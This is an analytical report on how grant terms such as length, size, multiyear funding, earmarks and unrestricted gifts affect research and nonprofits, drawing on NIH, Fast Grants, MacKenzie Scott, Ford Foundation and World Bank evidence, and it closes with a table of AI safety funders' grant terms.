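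Fiscal year 2026 began with a six-week government shutdown, and NIH didn't get a full-year budget until February. By the end of June it had committed $18 billion, only 53% of its estimated budget for outside grants, according to *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026 (Oct. 1-June 30)* (2026) from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents many of the institutions that receive NIH money. That left about $16 billion to commit in the last three months of the fiscal year.

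NIH committed all its money by the deadline in both years, but it made fewer awards in 2025 than in 2024, and fewer again in 2026, according to the latest figures in the AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). The number of awards fell in every category of grant, including research projects and training. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*, NIH spent more on awards in fiscal year 2025 than its average for 2022 to 2024, although it made fewer of them.

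A change in how NIH pays for grants probably explains much of this. Normally NIH commits the money for a four-year grant one year at a time. Under multiyear funding, it commits the cost of all four years at the start. *Increased Use of Multi-Year Funding Reduces Chances of Research Ideas Being Funded* (2025), a leaflet from ACT for NIH, a group that campaigns for NIH's budget, gives the example of a $2 million grant. Committing the full sum at once uses money that could have paid for the first year of four such grants.

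Multiyear funding is also a convenient way for an agency in a hurry to use up its budget, since it can commit $2 million by processing one grant instead of four. According to the AAMC, NIH relied heavily on multiyear funding in the last months of fiscal year 2025. It did so partly because of the rush and partly because OMB had told it to make more awards this way.

Suppose a funder has $200 million a year and makes 100 new grants annually, each worth $500,000 a year for four years. It then starts paying for every new grant up front, while still paying for its existing grants year by year.

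| Year | Cost of existing grants | Left for new grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $150M | $50M | 100 |
| First year after | $150M | $50M | 25 |
| Second year | $100M | $100M | 50 |
| Third year | $50M | $150M | 75 |
| Fourth year onwards | none | $200M | 100 |

The number of new grants recovers by the fourth year, but by then the funder has made 150 fewer grants, worth $300 million, than it would have otherwise. The money is held in commitments that labs haven't yet drawn on. If NIH switches only partly, the drop is smaller, but each further increase in the share it pays up front causes another drop.

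The labs that win these grants gain the most, because the government commits the full term's money to them instead of making a new commitment every year. Federal grantees can draw only the cash they need soon, so the Treasury keeps the rest until they need it. Scientists who would have won a grant under the old system lose out.

The National Cancer Institute made about 400 new grants in fiscal year 2025 instead of the 700 it had expected, according to ACT for NIH. In its July 2025 funding policy, the institute estimated that it would fund 4% of R01 and exploratory R21 grant applications in the coming year, down from 9%, according to the AAMC. If the stimulus projects are any guide, the proposals now being rejected would have produced research only slightly less influential than the funded ones.

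Few new and renewed R01s received multiyear funding before fiscal year 2025, when 367 did, according to the AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026). By the end of June 2026, NIH had committed $769 million in multiyear funding to new and renewed research projects, compared with $179 million by the same point in 2025. Congress limited the practice for fiscal year 2026, but only to NIH's 2025 level, which was already unusually high.

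Most labs still depend on annual renewals, and more of these are now late. Scott and Ross (2026) report in *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ* that the number has been growing since they first noticed the problem in 2025. By late June 2026, more than 400 projects were over 60 days past their expected renewal. These labs are in the middle of projects that NIH has already approved, whereas the labs in Tham's study were waiting to start a new term. It is too early to know how many staff the current labs will lose. If the earlier pattern holds, those with only one grant will lose the most.

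### Money that went back to the Treasury

After Brexit, the UK government set money aside to join Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, but a political dispute kept the UK out. In early 2023, the science department returned about £1.6 billion of this money unspent to the Treasury, which could then use it outside science. British scientists still got into the programme when the UK joined in January 2024, without having to pay for the years it had missed, but they lost the chance to use the returned money for other research in the meantime.

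Both the earmark and the deadline contributed to this. If the money had been for science in general, the department could have spent it on British research before the year ended. If it had been reserved for Horizon but had no deadline, the department could have kept it until the dispute was over. The department could have asked the Treasury for either change, but the Treasury had an obvious reason to refuse.

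### Extensions and carryover

No-cost extensions and carryovers should prevent some of these losses, but there seems to be very little research on whether they do. Most of it describes how recipients use the extra time, without comparing them to recipients who were refused it.

Tham's study has some indirect evidence that extending a grant may only postpone a funding gap. NIH awards R01s for at most five years, so those that ran for six had probably used a one-year extension. They were more likely than other R01s to have a gap before renewal, which Tham attributes to their having already used their extension. However, labs that needed an extension may also have been in more trouble to begin with.

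The lab also needs money left. A group that spends $25,000 a month needs $50,000 left to get through a two-month delay, and one that has spent its whole budget on schedule gains nothing from a later end date. The university administrator Tham interviewed said scientists often spent money from a new grant early but rarely saved money from an old one for later.

A small Australian scheme shows that a one-year limit can be too short. *Bursaries, writing grants and fellowships* describes 35 small grants that a primary care research programme made between 2002 and 2005. The national funder worked in one-year cycles, so each grant was initially for a year at most. About half of the recipients needed longer to collect data, analyse it and publish, sometimes because other work had delayed them. The programme kept supporting them without increasing their grants. More than 80% finished within two years,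 and the slowest took 29 months.

Without the extra time, many of these projects would presumably have ended unfinished, after the programme had paid for most of the work. But most of the recipients were fitting small projects around other jobs. A full-time team has to pay its staff during the extra months, so it can't make a fixed grant last nearly as long.

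## Asking researchers: experiments and surveys on grant terms

Real grants rarely differ only in length, so researchers can describe hypothetical grants to scientists and ask what they would do with them. Myers and Tham (2023) did this in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* with 4,175 US professors in every major field, from engineering to history.

Myers and Tham emailed about 132,000 professors, a random half of those they had found at some 150 universities with large research budgets. Only 3.3% completed the survey. To see whether the people who answered were unusual, they randomly varied the rewards and reminders in their emails. About 1.9% of professors responded without any encouragement, compared with 4.5% of those who got the most. The answers showed no clear change as the response rate rose, which suggests that the professors who needed persuading held similar views to those who didn't.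 The views of people who would ignore any number of reminders are still unknown.

### Longer and larger grants

In the first experiment, each professor imagined receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length drawn at random. The professor then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would make possible.

Each hypothetical grant could pay for any research project and had a fixed amount and end date. Myers and Tham stated these terms so that professors wouldn't assume their own. Among real grants, an extra year comes with about $500,000 more on average, so a professor might otherwise have assumed that a long grant was also generous in other ways. A professor who expected a no-cost extension might have treated a three-year grant as a four-year one. Since none of the grants had a stated purpose, the experiment tests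 the effects of amount and deadline but not of an earmark.

The table shows how often professors chose each change. It also gives the approximate effect, in percentage points, of doubling a grant's length or amount, based on Myers and Tham's estimates.

| Change | Professors who chose it | Doubling the length | Doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
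| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue less related projects | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only three of these ten effects are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Longer grants and larger grants both made professors less concerned with speed, and larger grants made them more likely to expand what they were already doing. Myers and Tham suggest that a new line of research may need scarce people, such as a postdoc with the right skills. In that case, a small grant would be enough to explore an idea, but a large one would be hard to spend on it.

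On average, longer grants didn't clearly increase risk-taking, but the effect differed between professors with and without tenure (a permanent post). In one of Myers and Tham's estimates, doubling a grant's length raised the share of tenured professors who chose riskier projects by about 3 percentage points and lowered it by nearly 4 points among those without tenure. Myers told Nature that professors whose contracts come up for renewal every year or two have to perform well before each renewal, whether their grant lasts five years or ten. Tenured professors also tend to have better reputations and more resources, so job security may not be the whole explanation. If it is the main one, a funder that offers a seven-year grant to an institute with one-year employment contracts may get little extra risk-taking.

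All these effects are small. Making a grant 30% longer and 15% smaller would change the share of professors choosing any one option by only about 1 percentage point. Even between the most extreme grants in the experiment, the share choosing speed differed by 17 percentage points, and the share choosing any other option differed by at most 11. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's terms probably matter more for who applies than for how the winners work.

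However, the experiment may understate the effect on the winners. A professor who would choose "riskier projects" with either a two-year or a ten-year grant counts as unaffected, even if the ten-year grant would lead them to take much bigger risks. The imaginary grant also came on top of whatever funding the professor already had. The biologist Carl Bergstrom told Nature that he didn't know what to make of the small effects. One explanation he offered was that changing a single grant doesn't change scientists' overall incentives enough. The Howard Hughes appointments, which seemed to have much larger effects, changed more of a scientist's situation at once.

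### What an extra year is worth

The second experiment measured how much grant money a later deadline was worth to professors. Each professor was asked to imagine a donor offering a choice between a shorter grant of a stated amount and a longer one, and to say how large the longer grant would have to be for the two to be equally attractive. The money would arrive immediately, but any left unspent at the end date would expire, with no extensions.

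On average, the shorter grant was $782,000 over three and a half years. Professors would accept about $607,000 if they had eight years to spend it, which means they gave up roughly $39,000 for each extra year. To estimate the trade-off more exactly, Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant of amount A and duration D is proportional to

A^γ × D^(1−γ),

where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1, and a higher γ means that money matters more relative to time. Their estimate of γ was 0.77. At this value, a professor would give up about $57,000, or 7%, to add a year to the average shorter grant. Someone with $1 million to spend in four years would accept about $810,000 to spend in eight. A 1% increase in the amount was worth more than three times as much as a 1% increase in the duration.

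Professors may care so little about deadlines because they have other money. In the model behind the estimate, a researcher gets less from each extra dollar spent in the same year, so it helps to spread spending out. Suppose a year's output is the square root of that year's spending. A researcher with no other funding and a grant of 1 unit to spend in one year would gain as much from a second year to spend it as from a second unit of money. If the researcher also has 3 units a year from other sources, the second unit of money is worth about 25 times as much as the extra year, because the other funding already keeps the work going. A small group that depends on one grant is more like the researcher with no other funding, so it may value a later deadline much more than the average professor does.

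In line with this, Myers and Tham found that professors who raised more money per hour of fundraising would give up less money for an extra year, about $47,000 compared with $72,000 for the least productive fundraisers. But Tham and Myers had reported the opposite five months earlier, in slides from a version of the study without the humanities, so this finding seems fragile. The overall preference for money over time was much the same in both versions.

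NIH introduced a similar trade in 2015 with its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, which gave scientists about 30% more time and 10–20% less money than they would otherwise have had. By the survey's estimate, 30% more time is worth only about 8% of the money. The award also promised more flexibility and less paperwork, which could make up the difference for some scientists. Early on, some welcomed the stability, while others feared that the smaller sums would force laboratories to lay people off.

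### The Fast Grants survey

A survey of scientists who received emergency money during the COVID-19 pandemic seems to show that grant terms matter far more. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants in April 2020, after learning that leading virologists were waiting for permission to use their existing grants for work on the new virus. They promised decisions within 48 hours and made more than 260 grants that year. The earmark was very broad, since a team could move its money to any plausible use related to COVID-19.

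Collison, Cowen and Hsu, who organised Fast Grants, later asked its recipients about science funding in general. They report in a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* that 78% would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. Of the recipients, 81% said their research would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely. The organisers concluded that the funding system keeps some of the world's best scientists from doing the work they think is best.

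About 80 scientists answered, according to the news story *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021). They had all won money from a scheme that began as a response to slow and inflexible funders, and many had just struggled to get funding elsewhere, so they are a poor guide to scientists in general. The story also says the question was about "unconstrained, permanent funding". If the scientists had permanent funding in mind, some of the 78% may have been thinking of security rather than the freedom to use the money for any purpose.

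The result doesn't contradict Myers and Tham's, because the two surveys measured different things. The Fast Grants survey asked scientists to compare their present restrictions with having none. Myers and Tham's grants all came without a stated purpose and differed only in amount and deadline, so their comparison couldn't show any benefit of free use. The Fast Grants question also covered all of a scientist's existing funding, while Myers and Tham asked about one extra grant.

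Even so, the professors Myers and Tham surveyed seem less eager to explore. Each had to choose two of the five changes, so random choices would have given each change 40%. Only 33% chose less related projects, while 61% chose to expand their ongoing work. Those who didn't choose less related projects might still be willing to explore, since they could have ranked that option third. But for most of these professors, a lack of unrestricted money doesn't seem to be the main reason they stay in their own area.

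### Time spent on grant administration

Restrictions can also take up a researcher's time without changing the research. The best-known figures come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US federal agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce paperwork. In its first survey, about 6,000 faculty members reported that administration took up 42% of the time they spent on federal projects (Rockwell 2009, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*). *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues 2014) reports the same average for 13,453 lead researchers, 26% of those contacted. By 2018 the figure was 44%, according to the National Academies.

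People often quote these figures as if scientists spent nearly half of their working lives on forms. In the 2012 survey, however, research took up only half of the working week and federal projects about three quarters of that, so the 42% comes to roughly 15% of all working time. A good deal of it also has little to do with earmarks:

| Activity | Share of time on federal projects | Would an unrestricted grant remove it? |
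|---|---|---|
| Writing proposals | 15.4% | In part, since funders can hold competitions for unrestricted money too |
| Administration before the award | 5.7% | Mostly not, since much of it is approvals and safety plans |
| Administration after the award | 13.6% | In part, such as tracking spending by project |
| Writing reports | 7.6% | In part, depending on what the funder wants to know |
| Active research | 57.7% | |

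Duties for studies on animals and human subjects were the most likely to take substantial time, but a laboratory should have to protect its subjects whoever is paying. The burden of effort reporting comes much more directly from earmarking. Researchers must document how staff divide their time between projects, so that each grant pays only for its own work. At least 80% of respondents had to do this, and almost half of those said it took substantial time.

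Comparing groups of respondents gives a rough idea of the total. The 6% with few systematic requirements lost 31% of their federal research time, while the 27% who dealt only with the most common requirements (project finances, personnel and effort reporting) lost 40%. The difference of 9 percentage points includes time spent hiring and managing people, which unrestricted money wouldn't remove, and the groups may differ in other ways. But both groups had to write proposals and reports, so the comparison leaves out the effort of defending a detailed project plan. The survey has no group with unrestricted grants to compare them with.

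A funder could reduce the burden without giving up its earmarks. Respondents thought that enough administrative help could cut the share of time they lost from 42% to about 31%. For some groups, a part-time grants manager might therefore help more than looser terms.

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that writing a proposal can improve the research, so not all of the time is wasted. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) found that scientists who spent more time raising money didn't spend significantly less time on research. Estimates of how long fundraising takes vary widely. Myers and Tham's professors spent an average of 9% of their working time on it, whereas 57% of the Fast Grants recipients said they spent more than a quarter of their time on applications.

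### Stated and actual choices

Experiments with hypothetical grants let researchers test terms that are rare in practice. Fewer than 1.5% of the real grants that Myers and Tham examined lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million, so records of real grants provide very little evidence about small, long ones. Actually paying the hypothetical grants in their first experiment would have cost about $3.2 billion. A survey can also record scientists' plans before anyone knows the results, while studies of publications tend to miss projects that failed and produced no papers.

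But respondents lose nothing by overstating how much they want to change their research, and their answers may not account for how hard it would be. In Myers's study of NIH calls, it took a lot of money to get scientists to change topic, which suggests that their skills and equipment, as well as their grants, keep them where they are. So the 62% of Fast Grants recipients who said they would work outside their field might find it harder than they expected.

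Payroll and tax records can also show harm to people who weren't surveyed. A professor might give up only $57,000 for another year, but when a grant lapses, postdocs and graduate students are the most likely to lose their careers in science. Some researchers told Myers and Tham that longer grants would let them offer their staff longer contracts. The amount researchers would give up for an extra year probably includes some of this benefit, but perhaps less than the staff themselves would pay for it.

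A funder could test the professors' answers with real money at little extra cost. If it normally awards $300,000 over three years, it could let each winner choose between that and $275,000 over four years. Based on the survey's average trade-off, the two options should be almost equally attractive. If nearly all the winners took the extra year, the survey's estimate of the value of time would be too low, at least for that funder's grantees.

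## Restricted and unrestricted money in charities and international organisations

In surveys like Myers and Tham's, people imagine receiving an unrestricted grant. Charities have received real ones, and these are becoming more common. *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh, 2025) reports that the unrestricted share of US foundation grants to nonprofits rose from 30% in 2016 to 42% in 2022. The largest example is the giving of MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon shares. By January 2026 she had given away about $26 billion, including more than $7 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

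### What charities did with MacKenzie Scott's gifts

Scott's team usually researches a charity quietly and then phones to announce the gift. The money has no stated purpose, no spending deadline and few if any reporting requirements. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US research group that advises donors, surveyed recipients over three years. The first survey had 277 responses from more than 700 recipients, according to Fortune (2022). The final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), uses answers from 813 of 1,894 organisations (43%), collected in the summer of 2024, up to four years after their gifts. The Center had received $10 million from Scott, but other donors paid for the study.

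The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year. The median grant from the larger foundations in the Center's records is $123,000. Recipients were also large, with a median budget of $7 million and 50 staff, whereas most US nonprofits have a budget of $500,000 or less.

Recipients spread the money widely. The table shows the share that had spent, or planned to spend, part of the gift on each of these uses:

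| Use | Share of recipients |
|---|---|
| Improving existing programmes | 62% |
| Starting new programmes | 61% |
| Building reserves | 56% |
| Upgrading technology | 47% |
| Innovating or taking risks in programmes | 45% |
| Raising salaries | 37% |
| Adding to an endowment | 23% |
| One-off staff bonuses | 13% |
| Paying off debt | 7% |

With no deadline, recipients also spent the money slowly. Organisations that got their gift in 2020 had spent a median of 60% of it by 2024, and only 15% of all recipients had spent everything. More than a third planned to make the money last six years or more.

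About two thirds of the recipients hired new staff with the gift, typically two people. Of those that hired, 97% had kept the new posts, and only 2% had cut posts they meant to be permanent. Over a third of leaders said the gift had reduced their burnout, and nearly 40% planned to stay in their jobs longer because of it.

The evidence on results is much weaker. Among organisations that used the money for new programmes, 56% called them very successful and fewer than 1% called them unsuccessful. But these ratings come from leaders judging their own work after a very generous gift. About a third collected no information on the gift's effects, and only 2% ran a randomised trial. The most common check was to count the people served.

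The survey also has no comparison group, so it can't show how recipients would have done without the gift. Scott picks charities with stable finances and good track records, and many would probably have grown anyway. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing recipients' tax filings with those of nonprofits that had similar budgets, fields and sources of income. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's spending had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% for the other nonprofits.

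The comparison is rough because the calendar years don't line up. Recipients' figures run from the year before each gift to two years after it, while the other nonprofits' figures run from 2020 to 2023. Prices and donations changed a lot in those years. The number of recipients with filings also falls from 1,087 in the year before the gift to 512 two years after.

### Whether other donors withdrew

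In the Center's survey of 243 foundation leaders, 53% said a drawback of Scott's approach was that other donors would think a charity with $5 million from her no longer needed their money. Only 16% said a gift from Scott would make their own foundation less likely to give.

Only a minority of recipients seem to have lost funders because of the gift. About 70% of leaders believed they had lost none, and 7% said a funder had told them it was leaving because of the gift. Half said the gift had made fundraising easier, while 13% said it had made it harder.

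Walsh's study of tax filings is a better test. She matched each of 567 nonprofits that received gifts averaging $8.4 million between 2020 and 2022 to four others with similar finances over several years. She then compared how the two groups changed, as Azoulay and colleagues did with the Howard Hughes investigators. The two groups had followed parallel trends from 2012 until the gifts.

For every dollar Scott gave, recipients received 64 cents more from other donors and governments than similar nonprofits did, counting the year of the gift and the two years after it. Charities that mainly provide services received an extra 91 cents, nearly all of it private. Those that mainly make grants received an extra 41 cents, and by the second year government grants had replaced the new private donations.

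Some of the 64 cents might have come without Scott's gifts. Walsh matched nonprofits on their finances but not on their field. Scott favoured groups working on poverty and racial equity, and if other donors also turned to those causes in 2020, the extra money would look like an effect of Scott's gifts. Walsh acknowledges that the method fails if the pandemic affected recipients and the comparison nonprofits differently.

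Even if the gifts attracted the money, the lack of restrictions may have contributed little. A large gift from a famous donor who vets charities is a strong endorsement, and 61% of the leaders in the Center's survey had used it as evidence of credibility with other funders. A restricted gift of $8.4 million from Scott might have attracted just as much. Neither study can test this, because both compare an unrestricted gift with no gift.

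The two studies give similar estimates of how fast recipients spent the money. Walsh found that their spending rose by 106% of the average gift over the same period, but the new income covered 64 points of that, so only about 42% had to come from the gift itself. Based on what leaders told the Center, the median recipient had spent 40% of a 2021 gift and 30% of a 2022 gift.

The two studies also differ on reserves. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues found that two years after the gift, recipients held twice as many months of expenses in reserve as similar nonprofits. Walsh found no significant change in savings relative to spending. Her estimate for cash and investments suggests larger reserves but is very imprecise, and her spending figures imply that more than half of the gift remained unspent. Recipients probably built up reserves, at least for a few years.

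Those reserves may not last. By the second year, recipients were spending about 50 cents more a year for each dollar of the gift but receiving only about 26 cents more a year from others. Walsh calculates that at this rate the reserves would run out about five years after the gift, and recipients would have to cut back. In the Center's survey, 7% of leaders expected a lot of difficulty in covering the costs the gift had created, and another 21% expected some.

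### Overheads and the starvation cycle

One of the main arguments for unrestricted money is that project grants often don't cover overheads, which are costs that projects share, such as rent, accounting and management. Suppose a nonprofit runs four projects, each with direct costs of $200,000. Its overheads are $240,000 a year, but its funders pay only an extra 10% of direct costs towards them. It then wins a fifth grant on the same terms, which raises its overheads by $40,000.

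| | Four projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Overheads | $240,000 | $280,000 |
| Total cost | $1,040,000 | $1,280,000 |
| Grant money for direct costs | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Grant money for overheads | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Shortfall | $160,000 | $180,000 |

Winning the grant adds $20,000 to the shortfall. If the nonprofit has $160,000 a year in unrestricted donations, it can afford four projects but not five. It might accept the fifth anyway and do without a finance manager.

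Gregory and Howard (2009), in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, argued that pressure to keep overheads low can reinforce itself. Funders expect unrealistically low overheads, so nonprofits cut them or report less than they spend, and the low figures then confirm what funders expected. Several studies that Walsh cites have found that people give less when more of the money goes to overheads, so a nonprofit that reports its overheads honestly may lose donors to one that underreports them.

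A funder can restrict a grant to one project without causing this problem, as long as it pays the project's full cost. If the fifth funder had paid 20% for overheads, its grant would have covered the $40,000 and left the shortfall unchanged.

Walsh used Scott's gifts to test whether charities were starved in this way. If they were, a nonprofit that had skimped on accounting and computers should spend an unusually large share of an unrestricted gift on them. Recipients spent more on overheads, but roughly in proportion to their other spending. The overhead share of spending rose by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The increase was no larger among nonprofits that had depended more on restricted money before the gift.

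This is evidence against starvation among Scott's recipients, but she had chosen them partly for their stable finances. A six-person group funded by project grants is much more likely to be short of money for overheads. The test also relies on what nonprofits report to the tax authorities. If they understate their overheads to please donors, as Gregory and Howard argued, they have the same reason to do so after the gift. Walsh also notes that an average of no change could result from increases at some nonprofits and decreases at others.

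She also looked for signs that managers had used their freedom to benefit themselves. Two years after the gift, the pay of the highest-paid employee was 9% higher than at similar nonprofits, and the pay of the next four was 13.6% higher. Other employees' pay rose by 5.8%. Walsh treats the larger raises at the top as a sign of the self-dealing that restrictions are meant to prevent, but she didn't test whether better pay improved the work or kept good people from leaving.

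She estimates that the raises for the top five could be worth 23 cents for every dollar of the gift and the extra donations, but this assumes that the raises are permanent and the extra donations are not. The five raises add up to about $73,000 a year, less than 1% of the average gift. A donor might well accept that cost to keep an experienced director.

Recipients also used about a quarter of their new spending to make grants to people and other organisations. Some of these recipients were service charities that had made few grants before. Walsh infers that these charities were running out of equally good uses for money in their own work. If she is right, splitting the same sum among more charities might have achieved more, even though each charity was free to spend its share as it liked.

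### The Ford Foundation's five-year grants

The Ford Foundation, one of the largest US foundations, found in an internal review that it was mostly making two-year project grants, even to organisations it had long supported, according to Devex, an international development news service. The foundation responded with Building Institutions and Networks (BUILD), which gave organisations five years of flexible funding, along with money and advice for strengthening their management. BUILD spent $1 billion on more than 340 organisations in 33 countries between 2017 and 2021, according to Philea (2023), an association of European foundations.

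NIRAS, a consultancy, evaluated the programme for Ford from 2018 to 2022. In *BUILD Developmental Evaluation*, Bisiaux and Dwyer-Voss studied how it affected the long-term capacity of up to 300 organisations working against inequality. *Ford Extends Its Experiment in Flexible Funding by $1 Billion* reports that, partway through, more than 85% of grantees said the support had made them significantly stronger, and more than two thirds had used it to attract other donors. These are again mostly recipients' own accounts, and Ford commissioned both this evaluation and the follow-up, *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025).

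The Ford Foundation's summary of BUILD's first phase attributes the benefits to the combination of a long commitment, flexible money and help with management, not to any one of them. Grantees said, for example, that long-term funding gave them room to think. As with the Howard Hughes appointments, every grantee received these terms together, so their effects can't be separated.

BUILD's funding for management was also a kind of earmark. Ford gave grantees general support plus money reserved for institutional strengthening, so that some of it went to functions that project grants tend to neglect. A grantee with entirely unrestricted money might have spent it all on its programmes.

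Comparing BUILD with Scott's gifts gives weak evidence about the effect of deadlines. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues note that recipients of both describe similar benefits, although only Scott's gifts have no time limit. BUILD's five years may be long enough that the end date hardly matters, or grateful recipients of any large grant may give similar answers.

The Ford Foundation increased general support from a third of its grantmaking budget in 2015 to 80% in 2022, by its own account. It has since ended BUILD as a separate programme and says it will include flexible support in most of its grants, though Devex reports that some people in the field worry the commitment will fade.

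### Earmarked projects at the World Bank

Studies of international organisations have an advantage over those of charities because they compare earmarked and unrestricted money within the same organisation. Donor governments traditionally made core contributions to bodies such as the World Bank, which decided how to use them. Since 1990, governments have increasingly given extra money earmarked for particular countries, topics or projects. By 2020, earmarked funds made up about half of the money going to international development organisations, up from almost nothing.

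Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, argue that donors who earmark money keep control over how it is used but lose some of the expertise they are paying for. A government uses the World Bank because the Bank's staff know more than its own officials about, for example, schools in the Congo. Enforcing an earmark requires extra reports and checks, which take up staff time and leave the Bank's experts with fewer decisions to make.

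To test this, they collected data on 7,571 projects that five development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020, of which 6,246 were the World Bank's. They counted a project as earmarked if any of its money was. They measured performance by the rating, from 1 to 6, that the organisation's evaluators gave to its own work on the project, such as design and supervision.

In the study, the World Bank rated earmarked projects about 0.07 points lower than other projects, after allowing for differences between countries, sectors and years. This effect is very small, equivalent to marking down seven in every hundred projects by one point. The effect on costs was larger. In a smaller set of about 3,100 projects, the Bank spent roughly 1.5 times as much on supervising earmarked projects as on comparable ones.

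Earmarked projects might also do worse because donors earmark money for pet projects that were weak to begin with. Heinzel and colleagues tried to rule this out by using donors' preference for some types of World Bank loan over others. They predicted whether a project was earmarked from how common earmarks were for its type of loan that year, then estimated the effect of earmarking using only the predicted variation. The estimated loss rose to nearly half a point.

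That larger figure is hard to trust, because the same method applied to costs implies that an earmarked project is about 20 times as expensive to supervise, which is not believable. Heinzel and colleagues could adjust for only some of the many differences between loan types. The simple comparison is probably a better guide to the size of the effect, even though it can't fully exclude the pet projects.

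The finding also didn't hold when Heinzel and colleagues looked at project outcomes instead of the Bank's own work. A donor that cares only about outcomes, such as whether children learn to read, would have little reason to change its behaviour on this evidence. One explanation is that the Bank makes up for the burden of earmarking with extra effort. On investment projects, it spent more on supervision when the money was earmarked, and its ratings fell less than on loans that support a government's general budget.

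The other four organisations add little evidence. Earmarked projects were rated significantly lower at the African Development Bank, but not at the Asian or Caribbean development banks, and the Caribbean bank had only 14 projects. They were rated slightly higher at the International Fund for Agricultural Development, though the difference could be due to chance. Heinzel and colleagues suspect that they have underestimated the total damage, because some of the burden of earmarking falls on the whole organisation and so affects core-funded projects too.

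Extra supervision matters more when supervision is a larger share of the total cost. If supervising a project normally takes 2% of its budget, making supervision 1.5 times as expensive adds only 1% to the total cost. For a small grant, a few reports can take up a tenth of the staff's time, so the same increase would be much more serious.

### Whether earmarks bring in more money

The comparison so far has been between equal sums, but donors may give more when they can choose what the money is for. Governments have to show their parliaments and auditors what aid has achieved, and they can't trace a core contribution to particular results. Heinzel and colleagues also cite research in which voters preferred earmarked aid because they worried about how organisations would spend the money.

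The growth of earmarked aid doesn't show whether the money was additional. Core contributions stayed roughly level while earmarked funds grew, so earmarks don't seem to have replaced existing core money. However, without the option to earmark, donors might have raised their core contributions or spent the money through their own aid agencies. Heinzel and colleagues leave the question open and say that the case for earmarks depends on the answer. Sweden and Belgium have already adopted policies to earmark as little as possible.

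Eckel, Herberich and Meer (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Directed Giving at a Public University*, asked some potential donors to give to the university's unrestricted annual fund. They asked others to give to the same fund, with the option to direct some or all of their gift to the college where they had studied. The option made people no more likely to give, but donors who had it gave significantly more, even though very few of them used it.

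If earmarking does raise more, a charity should compare a larger restricted sum with a smaller unrestricted one. Suppose an appeal would bring in $100,000 unrestricted or $125,000 restricted. The restricted appeal is better if a restricted dollar is worth more than 80 cents of unrestricted money to the charity. If the restricted appeal raised only $110,000, a restricted dollar would have to be worth at least about 91 cents. In the earlier example of a movable budget, the earmark would have to bring in 12.5% more to break even.

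Many earmarks would pass this test easily. If the earmark doesn't bind, a restricted dollar is worth nearly as much as an unrestricted one, apart from the paperwork. If it does bind, or the grant doesn't cover overheads, the extra money may not be enough. In the five-project budget above, the last grant brought in $220,000 but left the nonprofit $20,000 worse off.

The university did better than either side of this comparison because it got larger gifts and most of the money was still unrestricted. A charity that raises small donations could also give donors the option to restrict their gifts, which few will use. This is less likely to work with a foundation, whose staff may have to justify each grant by its purpose and so have more reason to restrict it.

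## How AI safety money is earmarked and pooled

AI safety funders can restrict money at several points on its way to a researcher. A donor can rule out whole areas before a grant-maker sees any applications, a fund can reserve part of its money for one theme, and a grant agreement can tie a team to one project. Most of these agreements are private, so the evidence comes from calls for proposals, public announcements and a few well-known cases.

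### What funders publish about their terms

In 2025, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered both earmarked and unrestricted money. A researcher could ask for the salaries and costs of a single project, and an existing nonprofit research organisation could ask for general support. Open Philanthropy gave priority to proposals in 21 listed research areas but expected to fund some work outside them.

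Coefficient Giving's newer programme, Project Tailwind, pays people to start AI safety organisations. The funder's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant, called pre-seed, seed and scale funding. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers credits for Tinker, its service for training language models further. It announced the credits in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), shortly after releasing models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify.

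The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It publishes the purpose of each grant, which is usually general support. The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds AI safety research through its calls for proposals.

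| Programme | What the money is for | Size | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, projects | One research project | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | Six months to two years; overheads up to 10% of direct costs |
| The same call, general support | The work of an existing research organisation | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | No period stated |
| Project Tailwind, pre-seed | Developing an idea and building a team | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months |
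| Project Tailwind, seed | Launching an organisation | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
| Project Tailwind, scale | Large new organisations, or the growth of proven ones | $20 million to $200 million or more | No period stated |
| Alignment Project | Alignment research projects | £50,000 to £1 million | Some projects also get computing |
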